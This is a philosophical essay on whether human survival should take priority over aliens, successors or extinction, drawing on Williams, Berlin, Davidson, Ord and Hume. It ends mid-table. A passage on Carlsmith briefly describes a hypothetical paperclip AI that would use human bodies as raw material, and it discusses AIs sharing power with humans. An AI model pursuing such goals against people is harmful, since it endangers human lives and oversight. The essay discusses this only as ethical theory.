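In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams agrees that there is no cosmic scale on which humans rank above other creatures, but adds that there is also none on which we rank low. He argues that people who find human life absurd because the universe is so vast mistake having no rank for having a low one.

Williams thinks that we can favour human beings without a cosmic ranking to justify it. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help because they are human, without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. This shows only that human beings are more important to us, which is hardly surprising. Williams says that if we defend this preference by claiming that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish, we are just expressing the same preference again. The variety of insects is as amazing as anything in evolution,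 yet we rate culture above it and still use insecticides.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer that some utilitarians use to correct our bias. This imagined observer takes in all the suffering in the world equally, and these utilitarians ask us to be guided by its view. Williams replies that if we really took in all that suffering, even for a moment, and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. He takes this as proof that the model is wrong. Crisp's test, in which one person lives through every experience, is rather similar, but Crisp took it as a sign that extinction might be good. Williams's version is less fair to the future because his observer notices only suffering, so we can infer little from it about what someone who also took in all the joy would choose.

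Williams's best-known case concerns benevolent, reasonable aliens who have had much more success than we have at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and as much of our culture as they need to. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that we already use all the time but never have to spell out, because no other animal on Earth can make a rival appeal.

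The collaborators may answer that the right moral principles are those that any rational being could share. Williams notes that such principles might recommend only that the two species leave each other alone. But he then imagines that the aliens, who are wise and know our history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone committed to rising above human prejudice could not rule out that her reluctance to agree was one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

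Williams gives the pluralist a reason to stand by humanity even if the aliens would run the planet better. But this reason concerns what she should do, and it doesn't show that the human future is the better outcome. She could side with humanity and still admit that an impartial judge might rank the alien world higher or be unable to rank the two.

### Does this excuse any group loyalty?

One objection to Williams is that a white supremacist can also say he is on his own side. The philosopher Julian Savulescu makes several criticisms of this kind, including that Williams underestimates how much favouring humans resembles racism and sexism, and that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against these criticisms.

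Williams tried to show that preferring human beings differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom stopped at "he's black". They made further claims about intelligence or character, which were false and helped to keep racists in power. Our preference for human beings doesn't depend on false claims like these. The victims of racism can also speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas animals can't. With animals, the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how white people should treat them is already prejudiced.

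The point about false claims is weak, because a racist who dropped those claims and said he simply preferred white people would still be wrong. The point about speaking for oneself is better, but it fails for the aliens, who can speak for themselves. Williams himself says that anyone who saw them only as creatures to be treated well or badly would have seriously underestimated the problem. So species loyalty looks more like loyalty to a race or nation when we use it to choose between two civilisations than when we use it to favour people over animals.

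Williams doesn't claim that loyalty justifies everything people do in its name. He accepts that it often comes with coercion, violence and lies about differences, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals. His comparison of the human resisters to Basque separatists also suggests a limit. A small nation may refuse to let a larger and better-governed one absorb it, but it may not massacre its peaceful neighbours to feel safe. Likewise, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be removed without justifying an attack on harmless aliens.

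A pluralist can easily explain this limit, because she counts loyalty as one value among several and the aliens' lives still matter. Korsgaard also accepts some partiality, but she thinks it justifies only limited favouritism in well-defined circumstances and never shows that the favoured person is absolutely more valuable.

Loyalty is also a weak defence of survival because not everyone shares it. The aliens presumably have the same reason to favour their own kind, and a third species with no ties to either has no such reason to favour anyone. Some humans may not feel loyal to humanity either. If Williams asked the sect that longs for the end of the species which side it was on, it could answer that it wasn't on his. He might doubt that its members had given up their identity as human beings, but he has offered no proof that they ought to keep it. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*,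 also thinks our reasons to care about the survival of the species are local and personal. People want successors who will think about them and their work, which is a respectable wish but won't persuade someone who doesn't have it.

### Successors who are partly human

Our altered descendants might count as human, though aliens plainly don't. Whether they do depends on which of Mogensen's two tests we use. One test is whether they resemble present people, which suits Cohen's conservatism. The other is whether they descend from us through changes we could endorse. Mogensen points out that our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, so requiring likeness could preserve those mistakes. Even so, working from these values might give us a better chance of a good future than leaving everything to nature or another species.

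The two tests disagree about some of these invented futures.

| Future | Must resemble us | Must come from changes we could endorse |
|---|---|---|
| People freely choose to become scanned minds with a human psychology | Survival, unless a living body matters | Survival |
| Each generation changes itself for good reasons, until nobody would recognise the result | Replacement | Survival |
| Someone secretly rewrites people's values but leaves the rest of their minds alone | Mostly survival | Replacement |
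| Artificial minds with no human values push us aside | Replacement | Replacement |

For the second test, we need to specify whose endorsement counts. If each generation only has to approve the next small step, the last generation could have values that the first would have hated. If present people must approve everything, future people can't correct mistakes we can't see. One could ask instead what we would approve if we understood the reasons for each change. Approval that the change itself produces shouldn't count, just as we wouldn't trust a drug whose only merit was that it made people glad they had taken it. We might count the result as survival if Williams's aliens argued us out of our prejudices, but it would look more like replacement if they removed the prejudices without asking us.

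Korsgaard says that we can't do animals any good by extensively changing their natures, because that amounts to substituting other animals for them. If the same is true of people, then someone who redesigns humanity to be happier may have a good reason to make the new beings happy, but she hasn't benefited the people they replaced.

### Which reasons favour humans over another civilisation

Suppose that only one of humanity and a flourishing alien civilisation with its own music and mathematics can continue. Many of the reasons for preferring human survival to an empty world then give humans no advantage. The aliens also have good lives and make discoveries, and if theirs are better than ours, those reasons favour the aliens. Frick's argument has the same problem, because the aliens may have all the capacities on which he bases humanity's final value.

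Cohen's conservatism does better. One of its two main parts is valuing humanity for its special relation to us, which gives a reason only to humans. The other is valuing humanity as the particular thing it is, which an alien could also do, much as an atheist can want to preserve a cathedral. But humans could value the aliens' civilisation in the same way, so this second part doesn't show whether humanity or the aliens' civilisation should continue.

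If the rival doesn't exist yet, however, the conservative reason applies only to humanity, because we can't conserve artificial successors that nobody has built or a clever species that might evolve after we have gone. Non-humans could accept this reason too. It could justify keeping humanity even if the successors would do somewhat better, though much better successors might outweigh it.

Wild animals, unlike the aliens, have no science or literature. A pluralist who thinks these are good in themselves therefore has a reason to prefer a human world to a world of wild animals, but she has to weigh it against what the animals would gain from our absence. So even if she claims threshold priority for survival over an empty world, she can't assume that it holds over a world of animals, and she has even less reason to assume that it holds over a world of flourishing aliens. Loyalty might still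 lead her to choose humanity over the aliens, but only as someone on the human side.

The comparison with aliens also assumes that we could recognise their civilisation as flourishing, which may be impossible if their aims fall outside what Berlin called the human horizon.

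## Whether values must be intelligible to us to count

Isaiah Berlin thought people can understand values they would never adopt. Someone today can see why Homer's heroes cared so much about honour, and can imagine living as they did without wanting to live that way. Berlin relied on this to separate pluralism from relativism. But he also thought human understanding has limits, and a defender of survival may be tempted to dismiss whatever is beyond those limits as worthless.

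### Entering into other people's values

Berlin took the idea from two eighteenth-century thinkers, Giambattista Vico of Naples and the German Johann Gottfried Herder. Vico thought that we can know human history in a way that we can't know nature, because human beings made it. A geologist can only study a stone from outside, but a historian reading the laws of a vanished people already knows what it is to fear punishment or want revenge, so with enough imagination she can work out what those laws meant to the people who lived under them. On Berlin's reading, Vico also thought that only a harsh and violent society could have produced Homer's poems. People in gentler ages can't write such poems, but they can still imagine their way into the world the poems describe.

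Herder thought that each people has its own centre of gravity and shouldn't be judged by the standards of another. Ferrell (2024), in *Metaphor as Method in the Writings of Isaiah Berlin*, traces Berlin's view of language partly to Herder. Berlin thought that people use language to express what they value as well as to cooperate, and that a language stores its speakers' experience. If so, someone who learns a foreign language very well also learns a good deal about what its speakers care about.

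Berlin's friend Arnaldo Momigliano, a classicist, thought that Berlin's account of cultures led to relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin sometimes attributed to Vico and Herder the view that cultures are so unified that the way the Portuguese eat is more like the way they speak than like the way Germans eat. If every custom gets its meaning from all the others, it is hard to see how an outsider could begin to understand any of them. Berlin later put the view more cautiously, saying that all human beings share a basic sense of good and evil, and that cultures with different values can at least understand each other's.

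### Trees and pins

Berlin uses the term "human horizon" for the range of values that people can understand one another as pursuing. In *My Intellectual Path*, an essay from the end of his life, he imagines meeting people who worship trees. If they told him that trees were symbols of fertility, or that the grove was sacred to Athena, he would understand them. But these people worship trees only because trees are made of wood, and when he asks why that matters, they repeat that it is wood. Berlin says he doesn't know what they mean.

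In another of his examples, a man sticks pins into people because he likes piercing resilient surfaces. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he doesn't mind hurting them either. His pleasure isn't very puzzling, since plenty of people enjoy popping bubble wrap. But we can't grasp how it could make no difference to him that the surface is somebody's arm.

A goal can fall within the horizon and still be terrible. Suppose a priest kills captives because he believes that the sun will otherwise stop rising. We can understand him, since we would also do a great deal to keep the sun rising, so we can tell him that it will rise anyway. If we had no idea what he was trying to achieve, we could stop him by force, but we couldn't show him that he was mistaken.

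Berlin wanted intelligibility to let us recognise that a foreign way of life aims at something good, and to let us criticise it in terms its followers could accept. The sect that longs for the end of the species has an intelligible goal, because most people can understand wanting suffering to stop. A pluralist therefore can't refute the sect by appealing to the horizon, but she can argue with its members in terms they could accept, by asking whether they have noticed what else would end along with the suffering.

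The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being able to understand a preference doesn't show that it is more than a matter of taste, since a champagne drinker can easily understand someone who prefers coffee. Berlin may have needed a stronger sense of "understand", in which we feel the pull of a value ourselves, as someone who stays with his family can feel the pull of the painting that drew Gauguin away from his own. This is a better way to tell values from tastes, but it works badly for other species. We feel no pull towards acorns, and we wouldn't feel the pull of an alien's delight in a sense that humans lack. A pluralist who adopts the stronger test should therefore use it only to identify human values, and leave open whether there are others.

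### Lions and other speakers

Vico's reason for thinking we can understand other people doesn't apply to other species, because humans didn't make those species' ways of life. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further, writing in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes how someone can master the language of a country with strange traditions and still not understand its people. We understand one another's words partly because we do many of the same things, and lions do very few of them.

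In *Straw Dogs*, John Gray quotes the gambler and conservationist John Aspinall, who replied to Wittgenstein's remark about lions that Wittgenstein clearly hadn't spent much time with them. The reply is partly right, because lions get hungry, look after their cubs and lie in the shade, and we would probably understand a lion who talked about any of this. We might not understand one who tried to explain what it is like to take over a pride and kill the previous male's cubs. Wittgenstein's remark is therefore more plausible as a warning about parts of a lion's life than about all of it.

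Donald Davidson comes close to the opposite view, that if a creature speaks at all, we can understand much of what it says. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) attacks the idea that two peoples might see the world through conceptual schemes so different that neither could make sense of the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he ties schemes to languages, so that two schemes differ only if speakers can't translate one language into the other. He then asks what could convince us that a creature was speaking a language we could never translate.

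Suppose a stranger says a word whenever a rabbit runs past. To guess that the word means "rabbit", we have to assume that he has seen the rabbit and is saying something true about it. If we thought he might be wrong about nearly everything, the word could mean anything. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) follows Davidson in treating it as required. We can still discover that we disagree with someone. In Davidson's example, your friend sees a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl", which is another kind of two-masted boat. Either he has misjudged the boat or he uses the word differently from you. You can work out which only because you agree about so much else.

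Davidson therefore concludes that we could never have good evidence both that a creature was speaking and that we could understand none of what it said. Any reason to think we couldn't interpret its noises would be an equally good reason to doubt that they were speech. He applied the same idea to values in another paper, *Mental Events*, where he says that an interpreter should try to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. If Berlin's tree worshippers gave no other answer, Davidson would probably suspect that someone had mistranslated "wood" or "worship".

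This argument offers hope of understanding aliens, but two speakers can agree about rabbits, boats and the weather and still disagree deeply about what makes life worth living. The argument also covers only creatures with a language. Few people would conclude that nothing is good for a rabbit because it has no language.

### What a nine-year-old cannot know

Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. None of them could understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If one of them suspected that there were truths no one like him could understand, he would be right. Nagel thinks cleverer beings could likewise understand truths that we cannot.

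A follower of Davidson could answer that the example makes sense to us only because we understand relativity. We have no similar example of a truth that is beyond us. But Nagel wouldn't expect us to have one, because we could at least partly understand any truth that we could state in enough detail to serve as an example.

Davidson discusses a more direct way of learning about minds we can't understand. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson asks how we could know that they were translating. We might know from the results. If the Saturnians read us instructions that they said came from Pluto, and we used them to build an engine that worked, we would have some reason to think that the Plutonians had a language and knew things. But we could still have no idea what the Plutonians cared about.

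Nagel says that even a detailed theory of a cockroach's sense of taste wouldn't tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it, and that the gulf in understanding may be "even more profound" for values, goals and forms of life. He doesn't prove that there are values beyond human understanding. But a pluralist who thinks people can be wrong about what is valuable has already accepted that something can have value without anyone recognising it. She would need a special reason to say that everything valuable must be recognisable by humans.

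### Ways of life that nobody here could adopt

Understanding a way of life is different from being able to live it. In *The Truth in Relativism*, a paper from the 1970s, Bernard Williams calls a confrontation between two ways of life "real" if both are genuine options for some group. A way of life is an option for people if they already follow it, or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality. Otherwise the confrontation is "notional". A young woman leaving a strict religious community for a secular city faces a real confrontation. People today can dress as medieval samurai but can't live as them, so their confrontation with that way of life is notional.

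Williams thought there is little point in judging a way of life right or wrong when the confrontation is purely notional, because the judgement has hardly anything to do with our own concerns. He called this the relativism of distance. A samurai's life may be quite intelligible to us, so by Berlin's standard we could criticise it, but Williams doubted that the criticism would matter much.

No human being could take up the life of creatures with very different bodies and minds, so our confrontation with their way of life would be notional in Williams's sense. We would still need to judge it if we had to decide whether our civilisation or theirs would continue, because the judgement would then matter a great deal, even though nobody was thinking of switching sides. Williams's distinction partly explains why the decision would be so hard. Nobody could compare the two ways of life from experience,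 as people who leave a religious community can.

The distinction also applies to our own descendants. The lives of people a hundred thousand years from now aren't options for us, and we may be unable to understand what they will care about. A defender of survival who dismisses everything unintelligible would therefore have to dismiss much of the long human future too.

### Why an unintelligible world doesn't score zero

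The tempting argument for human survival goes like this:

1. Something is valuable only if human beings could understand someone pursuing it.
2. Human beings couldn't understand anything that these aliens pursue.
3. So nothing that the aliens pursue is valuable.
4. Human life contains many valuable things.
5. So the human world is better.

If the aliens talk, Davidson gives us a reason to doubt the second premise. But the first premise has a deeper problem, because it assumes that values we can't recognise don't exist. Berlin was more careful. He says that if he can't conceive what the tree worshippers' life would be like, he can't even call their values subjective. He withholds judgement rather than concluding that their lives are worth nothing.

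Someone could defend the first premise with Berlin's claim that values are human creations. If "valuable" just means valuable by human standards, an unintelligible world may well contain nothing valuable. But that would be a reason to prefer the human world only for someone who already favours human standards, perhaps out of loyalty to humanity. It also wouldn't show that the aliens' lives were not good for them.

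The aliens could also use the argument against us. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel imagines Martians who can't conceive of human experience. He says they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be us. They would be just as wrong to conclude that nothing in our lives matters. A pluralist can't accept the argument when humans make it and reject it when Martians do, unless she has some other reason to trust human understanding more.

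Berlin regretted the loss of values he couldn't name. In a letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recalls that Herder condemned Rome for crushing the peoples of Asia Minor, such as the Cappadocians, about whom we know nothing. Berlin sympathises with Herder and says they might have contributed something valuable. The Cappadocians were human, so he could assume he would have understood them if he had met them, which he couldn't assume about aliens. Even so, he didn't treat his ignorance of what the Cappadocians valued as a sign that nothing had been lost.

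### What we know about human life

We have much better evidence about what is good in human life than about what is good in a life we can't understand. We know what friendship is like from having friends, and we can read what people thousands of years ago said about theirs. How much this evidence helps depends on what we are comparing survival with.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a pluralist thinks that the human future is worth somewhere between −2 and 8 overall, on a scale where an empty world is worth 0. Then she learns more about human life and narrows the range to between 2 and 6. (A single scale is a simplification, but she could make the same point about each value separately.)

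| Alternative to survival | Its possible worth | Human future from −2 to 8 | Human future from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 0 | She can't tell which is better | Survival is better |
| Unintelligible world | −20 to 20 | She can't tell which is better | She still can't tell |

An empty world contains no way of life that we could misunderstand, so learning more about human life can settle whether human survival is better than an empty world. But a world whose values are unintelligible to us may contain great goods or great horrors. If a pluralist assigns that world a value of 0, she mistakenly treats it as though it were empty, and survival ranks higher only because of that mistake.

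She might reply that 0 is a sensible estimate because it is halfway between −20 and 20. But the range is symmetrical only because the example makes it so. To say that an alien world is as likely to be terrible as wonderful, she would need to know something about aliens. If she knows only that their society has lasted a million years, she might guess that they benefit from it. But she may not be sure whether termites benefit from building mounds, which they have also done for millions of years.

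This doesn't make the two worlds unranked, because more information could still show her that one is better. She is unlikely to be completely ignorant about a world she can observe. If its inhabitants pull back from injuries, guard their young or return to the same place every year when nothing forces them to, she has some evidence about what goes well or badly for them, although it may mislead her. If they talk, she can start by learning their words for things both sides can observe, such as rabbits and the weather, and see how much more she can understand from there. She would need to learn at least some of what they want before the two sides could strike a bargain.

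## What trade between different values can and cannot support

To bargain with someone, you need to know what they want, but not why. Berlin couldn't see why anyone would worship wood, but he could still have sold a pine grove to people who did. So a pluralist might hope to trade with creatures whose values lie beyond the human horizon, or with people whose values she can't weigh against her own. If both sides gain from trade, perhaps she can defend human survival without deciding whose values are better.

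### Two parcels of land

Suppose two peoples, X and Y, share a river valley and a salt marsh. X values the whole valley at 8 and the whole marsh at 2, while Y values them at 3 and 7. If each people has half of each parcel, X's share is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to X, and Y's is worth 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 to Y. If X trades its half of the marsh for Y's half of the valley, their shares are worth 8 to X and 7 to Y, so both prefer the exchange.

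The trade works without a shared measure of value because each side judges it by its own ranking. If we multiplied all of Y's scores by 100, Y would still gain, going from 500 to 700. But we can't add X's 8 to Y's 7 and say the world is 5 points better, since we don't know how a point for X compares with a point for Y. Even Korsgaard, who thinks value is tethered, could call the trade an improvement, provided nobody else (such as the birds in the marsh) loses by it.

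*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) analyses bargains like this using Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no other available arrangement is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Giving the valley to X and the marsh to Y is Pareto optimal, while splitting each parcel in half is not. Giving X everything is also Pareto optimal, because any change would make X worse off. But Y would refuse that arrangement, because no party will freely accept a bargain that is worse for it than the default, which is what happens if nobody trades.

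The table gives the best bargain each side could get under different defaults, if the other side accepted terms that left it no worse off. X's score comes first in each pair.

| Default | Scores without a bargain | Best bargain for X | Best bargain for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds half of each parcel | 5 and 5 | 8.6 and 5 | 5 and 8.1 |
| X holds three quarters of each parcel | 7.5 and 2.5 | 9.3 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 7.2 |
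| X holds everything | 10 and 0 | None | None |

When X starts with more land, Y can still gain from trade but may have to settle for much less, and if X starts with all of it, Y has nothing to offer. We can't determine which starting division is fair from the parties' rankings alone.

### Moral trade

People can also trade because their moral views differ, which Ord calls moral trade. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets more of what they care about. In another example, Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. They send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, since both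 would rather help a charity they like than make donations that cancel out.

Someone who wants humanity to continue could make a similar deal with someone who thinks, as May tentatively does, that extinction might be good. The first might campaign against factory farms if the second stopped arguing for extinction. Both could think the world was better for it, although they would still disagree about extinction.

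People with different values would find it much harder to bargain over extinction itself, because they can't divide it like land. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than join the other's. If this happens every week, they can take turns. If it happens once, they can toss a coin, or the one who gets their way can donate to the other's favourite charity. Nobody can take turns between survival and extinction, and few people who want humanity to survive would let a coin toss decide it. They could pay the other side to accept survival, but if they accepted extinction instead, nobody could pay them afterwards.

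Moral trade also requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon when she is away, which Ord calls factual trust. She also needs counterfactual trust, that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Receipts or a deposit can help with the first, but contracts do little about the second. Some people might behave worse to be paid to stop. A man who cares nothing for animals could start eating meat in the hope of an offer, and a cynic could start campaigning for extinction for the same reason.

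Ord accepts that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only according to the moral views of the people who make it. Outsiders may think it makes things worse, and if there is a correct moral view, they may be right. He thinks this is unlikely to be a general problem, because people's moral views probably cluster near the correct one. That is a reasonable hope for Victoria and Paul, but less reasonable for a bargain with creatures whose values we can't understand, because we have no idea what their views cluster near.

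### When one side can do without the other

In the land example, X scores 8 by trading but would score 10 if Y did not exist. Trade therefore protects Y only while removing Y would lower X's score by more than 2 points. A war that took 3 points from X would leave it with 7, so X does better to trade. If a new weapon reduced that loss to 1 point, X would end up with 9 and do better to fight, at least by these scores. X is in danger too, because Y scores 7 by trading and would score 10 if X did not exist.

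Y might be able to buy its safety. Suppose removing Y would cost X some amount *c*, less than 2, so that X would end up with 10 − *c*. To match that, Y must hand over a share *t* of the marsh such that

8 + 2*t* = 10 − *c*

which means that *t* = 1 − *c*/2. Y keeps the other *c*/2 of the marsh, which it values at 3.5*c*. If removal would cost X 1, Y can keep half the marsh, worth 3.5. If it would cost X only 0.1, Y can keep a twentieth of the marsh, worth 0.35. If it would cost nothing, Y has to give up everything, and even then X gains nothing by letting Y live.

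Hume describes a very similar situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. If we wanted something they had, they would have to give it up at once. Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us and they couldn't have property rights against us. In his view, rules of justice depend on their usefulness, and such rules would be useless between such unequal parties.

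Hume says that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine the same of the people they called Indians, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. We should be suspicious of anyone who claims to have met creatures too weak to count, since the claim is so convenient for the person making it. Hume also thinks that justice extends further when separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. Trade might therefore bring strangers under the protection of justice, but on his account they could lose it if they stopped being useful.

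A pluralist can reject this account and hold that fairness is a basic value, owed even to creatures who can't retaliate. She then has a reason to protect Y that doesn't depend on trade. Gentleness alone might not preserve Y, because a kind conqueror could care for the last members of a species while preventing them from having young.

Most real trade gives both sides more reason for peace than the land example does, because people also make things for one another instead of only dividing what already exists. If Y also makes medicines that X values at 4, X gets a total value of 12 with Y and 10 without it, so X would be worse off removing Y even if doing so took no resources. But this protection may last only until X learns to make the medicines itself.

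### Living together without agreeing

Ways of life can crowd each other out even when nobody is fighting. Li (2009), in *Coping with Incommensurable Pursuits*, describes a similar problem within a single life, where two pursuits are opposed if, past some point, more of one means less of the other. Someone who spends years writing a book has less time for her family, so she has to find a balance. Two societies that need the same land also have to find a balance, but neither can do it alone.

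In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, John Gray argues that people who follow different ways of life should look for a modus vivendi, meaning terms for living together in peace without agreeing on what is good. A monastery and a nightclub on the same street might agree on a closing time because the monks want sleep and the owner wants to keep his licence. Ord mentions that John Rawls used the term for an agreement that serves each side's purposes, and contrasted it with one that the parties support "for the right reasons".

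Rawls thought that an agreement of the first kind was fragile, because a side that gained enough power might no longer need it. The land example supports this. Gray thinks some kinds of peace are unacceptable, because torture and genocide are evils for anyone who suffers them, whatever their way of life. I think he is right, but this limit can't come from the bargaining, because a strong party may well get more of what it wants by ignoring the limit.

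Stuart Hampshire, another Oxford philosopher, expected conflicts between values to continue as long as there were people. In *Justice Is Conflict*, he argues that people who can't agree on what is good can still share fair procedures for handling their disputes. These procedures rest on the principle of hearing the other side, which courts and parliaments follow in different ways. He thought a person does something similar when weighing the arguments for and against an action before deciding.

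A fair hearing would let the sect that longs for extinction speak, and would make its members listen to people who want to live. It protects weaker parties better than bargaining does, because someone with nothing to offer can still have a good case. But it requires people who are willing to listen, and they may still reach the wrong answer. If everyone alive voted to have no more children, the procedure might have been fair to all the voters, but we could still ask whether extinction was worse than survival.

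### Larger bargains and threats

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, is partly about whether trade could produce a very good future when only a minority aims at what is really good. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar future, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could settle the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both would get almost everything they wanted, much as X and Y did with the valley and the marsh.

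Forethought also discusses "hybrid goods", which satisfy two sets of values with the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. A pluralist can look for goods that satisfy several of her own values. In an example from Ord, Alex wants to fly to Paris but worries about the climate. He decides to fly and pay to offset twice the carbon the flight emits, which he thinks serves both his wish to travel and the climate better than staying at home.

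In the earlier worked example, extinction scored 0 for human achievement, 5 for freedom from suffering and 8 for wild nature. If people gave up some achievements to restore wild nature and reduce suffering, and reached a future that scored 7, 5 and 8, that future would match extinction on two values and beat it on the third, so survival would be better under every weighting that gave achievement any weight. Compromise could strengthen the case for survival, but only by producing a better human future than the original one.

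Forethought thinks that trade is especially unlikely to benefit both sides when each always wants more resources and has a different, very specific use for them. Even similar values can be hard to reconcile, as when two people both care most about worship but worship different gods. In the land example, if Y also valued the valley at 8 and the marsh at 2, no exchange could make both better off than equal shares would. So we might easily understand aliens who wanted exactly what we want, but find it harder to trade with them than with aliens who most wanted things we value less.

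Threats are a more serious problem. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. If very bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, even a small risk that someone carries out such a threat could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. A pluralist who thinks that agony is very hard to outweigh should therefore be wary of assuming that more bargaining is always better.

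A successful threat can look like a trade. Suppose X and Y have made their exchange, and X then threatens to poison the marsh unless Y hands over half of it. If Y gives in, it keeps 3.5 rather than 0, and X rises from 8 to 9. Given the threat, both prefer this to a poisoned marsh. We call it extortion because we think Y was already entitled to an unpoisoned marsh. That judgment depends on a view about what each side may do when there is no agreement, and we can't get that view from the two rankings.

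### Restraint without a bargain

Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* discusses ethical norms that could protect Y even when removing it would take few resources. Clippy is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use our bodies as raw material. Carlsmith argues that we differ from Clippy in more than what we would like to fill the universe with, because human ethics also includes ways of treating those who want different things. If some aliens don't want us to kill them, that is in itself a reason not to, even if we think their projects are pointless.

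We can add this reason to the land example by supposing that X gives Y's wish to go on living a weight of 3 on X's own scale. X then scores 11 if Y lives and 10 if Y is removed, so X would let Y live even if removing Y took no effort or resources. But X now cares about Y as well as the land, and it could have come to care about Y without trading.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes that they become so rich by honest means that nearly all the resources of the future go into paperclips, while everyone else lives safely with plenty of room. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing everyone else and taking their property. A pluralist can agree on both points, refusing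 to attack the sect while still thinking that its future is worse than one with more joy and understanding.

Carlsmith extends this tolerance to artificial minds. If AIs with moral status already share the world with us, he thinks it plausible that they should have some say in its future, even if their values differ from ours. Excluding them just because they aren't human would be speciesism, and excluding them because their values differ could justify excluding many humans too. He doesn't extend this tolerance to AIs that want to murder or torture.

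Carlsmith also sees practical benefits in restraint, since it saves resources the two sides would otherwise waste on fighting. But these benefits usually depend on the sides having broadly comparable power, which is close to Hume's point. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may have comparable power during some crucial period, even if they don't later. He admits that restraint may not be enough for a good future, because every law and property right could remain in force in a world without love, joy or even consciousness.

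### Those who cannot bargain

The parties to a trade have to exist, understand each other's offers, and be able to keep an agreement. Future people don't exist yet, so they can't offer us anything in return for being born. Forethought similarly notes that people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence. If the last generation decided to have no children, they could still keep every agreement they had made.

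Most animals can't understand an offer to trade. The honeyguide, an African bird that leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind, is one partial exception, but nobody can ask it what it would accept in return for its forest. Forethought observes that past reforms often happened because mistreated groups protested or went on strike, which chickens can't do. It adds that people may one day design digital minds that never complain about serving us, even if their servitude is bad.

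These beings can still benefit from bargains that others make. Paul gave up meat because Victoria cared about animals, and someone who cares about future people could pay others to reduce the risk of a plague. But then the outcome depends on how much existing people care and what they can offer. If nobody cared about the chickens, no bargain would help them, although they would suffer just as much.

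Extinction also weakens one of the main reasons for keeping agreements. Ord points out that people who expect to deal with each other many more times have a reason to keep their side of a bargain, so that the arrangement can continue. If X wipes out Y, X loses the benefits of later trade, but Y can't retaliate or refuse to deal with X again, and no court can compensate Y. The prospect of losing future trade may still restrain X, but only if X values that trade more than Y's land.

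Suppose X and Y have traded peacefully for centuries, and then a disaster strikes that only one of them can survive. Each scores its own survival at 10. Their history of trade gave each a good reason to let the other live while both could, but it gives an outsider no reason to save one rather than the other. It also doesn't show that the survival of either would be better than an empty world, because the trade benefited peoples who already existed. However, X and Y must each survive to pursue anything else they value, and that might support a different argument for giving survival priority.

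## Survival as the condition of other human values

One argument for putting survival before every value that depends on it is that people who love music or care about justice can pursue what they value only if they stay alive. Pluralists have a particular reason to like this argument, because it doesn't seem to require measuring how much survival is worth. It resembles an argument from the philosophy of law that had a more modest aim, to explain why all societies share certain rules.

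### Hart's minimum content of natural law

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford and a close friend of Berlin's, asked how much truth there is in the old doctrine of natural law, which holds that people can discover by reason how they ought to behave. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains that the doctrine belonged to a view of nature in which each kind of thing has a proper end. An acorn's end is to become an oak. On this view, human beings desire their end because it is their end, rather than the other way round. Aristotle thought this end included cultivating the intellect, and Aquinas added knowing God.

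Hart discards most of this and keeps only survival, which he treats as something people happen to want. He then takes five truisms about human beings and the world they live in, and works out what rules people would need to live together.

| Truism | What people need because of it |
|---|---|
| They can easily injure one another | Rules against killing and violence |
| They are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep | Mutual restraint and compromise |
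| They care about others, but only up to a point | Rules that angels wouldn't need and devils wouldn't keep |
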